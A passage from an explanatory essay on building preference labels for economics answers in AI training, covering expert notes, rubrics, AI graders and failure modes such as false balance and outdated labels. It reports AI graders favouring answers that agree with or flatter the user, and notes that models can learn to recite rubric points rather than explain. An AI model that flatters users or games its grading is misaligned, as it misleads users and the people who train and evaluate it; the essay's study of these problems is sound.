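Economists also tend to average over winners and losers. Suppose a trade agreement gains 90 people $100 each and costs 10 people $500 each. The total gain is $9,000 and the total loss is $5,000, so the average person is $40 better off. An economist may prefer an answer that says "people gain on average" and stops there. That answer is true, but one of the ten people who lose would learn nothing from it about their own situation. The instructions should require answers about average effects to say who loses and roughly how much, whenever a source gives that information.

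Economists' time is expensive, so it is better spent writing notes and checking samples than labeling thousands of comparisons. The influence method that Min and colleagues used to find suspicious labels could help choose which comparisons to check. Nearly half of the 100 comparisons it flagged were mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. It worked with as few as 50 trusted examples, but these must resemble the data being checked. The method was much less accurate when they came from a different collection.

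Min and colleagues also simulated a lay rater who learned from an expert's labels. Adjusting the lay rater's priorities increased agreement with the expert's choices by 15.8%. But in the simulation, the lay rater and the expert saw the same scores for correctness and differed only in how much weight they gave to correctness, length and other qualities. Lay raters and economists disagree about what is correct on rent caps, so the gain there would probably be smaller.

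### Written rubrics

A developer can use a rubric to turn an economist's judgment into a checklist that anyone can apply. For the tariff question, the rubric might give two points for saying that importers pay the tax, two for saying that Americans bore most of the cost in 2025 and one for giving a date. It should also subtract four points for saying that foreign countries pay most of it. Without the penalty, an answer could make all the correct points, add that foreign countries pay most of the tax, and still get full marks.

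Rubrics make grading more consistent, and a developer can read, date and correct them. But one person's mistake in a rubric affects the grading of every answer to that question. Rubrics also reward answers for covering the listed points, so a model can learn to recite those points without explaining how they fit together. For contested questions, the rubric should give points for the evidence on each side and none for reaching a particular verdict.

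### AI graders

AI models can apply notes and rubrics to far more answers than people can, but they have their own preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while trying to keep everything else the same, then asked people and models which version was better.

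Three AI graders (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the more agreeable version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Four reward models trained on preference data chose it at a rate close to that of people.

The 80% result doesn't measure how often AI graders reward false claims, because the questions expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical work, and the agreeable answers often flattered the user. The three graders also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, an AI grader that prefers agreeable answers would be a poor judge of replies to a user who asks why NAFTA made the country poorer.

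The graders' preference for vague answers may matter even more in economics. Bharadwaj and colleagues define a vague answer as one that makes many broad statements instead of a few specific ones, and they suggest that raters penalize broad statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. For example, "Trade has many complex effects" is safe to say about any trade agreement, and a grader who rewards it will teach a model to hedge on settled claims. The vagueness test used questions about language-processing research, so the preference may be weaker or stronger for economics.

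When reward models were trained on extra pairs with the exaggerated version marked as worse, their disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, averaged over the five features. A developer could make similar pairs about economics, marking a specific answer as better than a vague one for each settled claim.

A developer can check whether a grader favors agreeable answers by giving it the same two answers about tariffs twice, once after a neutral question and once after a user has said that foreign countries pay. If the grader's choice changes, the user's opinion is affecting the grade. Supplying the source note should make this less likely, but a rubric that stresses supportiveness can make it more likely.

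The most promising of these options is probably a combination in which economists with different outlooks write the notes and rubrics, lay raters apply them, and AI graders take over a subject only after their grades agree with carefully checked human labels on it. Raters then only need to read a source accurately, which is much easier than learning economics.

### How labeling failures show up

A model shows false balance when it says economists disagree about a settled question, such as who pays a tariff. Counting false statements alone will miss this error. It shows up as a similar rate of hedging on settled and contested claims. If a model says "economists disagree" in 60% of its answers about the minimum wage and 55% of its answers about tariffs, it has learned hedging as a style. Likely causes are raters who find a balanced tone safer and AI graders that favor vague answers.

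**False certainty on contested claims.** A model gives a definite answer on whether a higher minimum wage destroys jobs and leaves out the evidence against it. Asking the question a hundred times in varied wording will reveal this if nearly every answer gives the same verdict without conditions. An accuracy score won't reveal it, because there is no agreed answer to score against. Possible causes include an incorrect label and raters who share an outlook, so the developer should check the votes behind the label before blaming the raters.

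**Outdated labels.** This failure is the hardest to notice, because raters using an old note will approve an answer that matches it, and the answer will also pass any test built from the same notes. Only a comparison with newer sources will reveal the problem. The AEA's minimum wage question is an example. In 1990, 82% of respondents agreed, with or without a proviso, so a developer using an 80% cut-off could have called the claim settled. By 2020 the share had fallen to 65%, well below that cut-off.

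How often a note needs rechecking depends on its claim. Notes about current unemployment or hiring need a new figure every month, and estimates for a policy still in force, such as the 2025 tariffs, need a check at least once a year. Notes about panel votes can go a few years without a check unless the panel votes again. The developer should record which version of a note each comparison used. When a note changes, the developer can find those comparisons and relabel or remove them before the next round of training.
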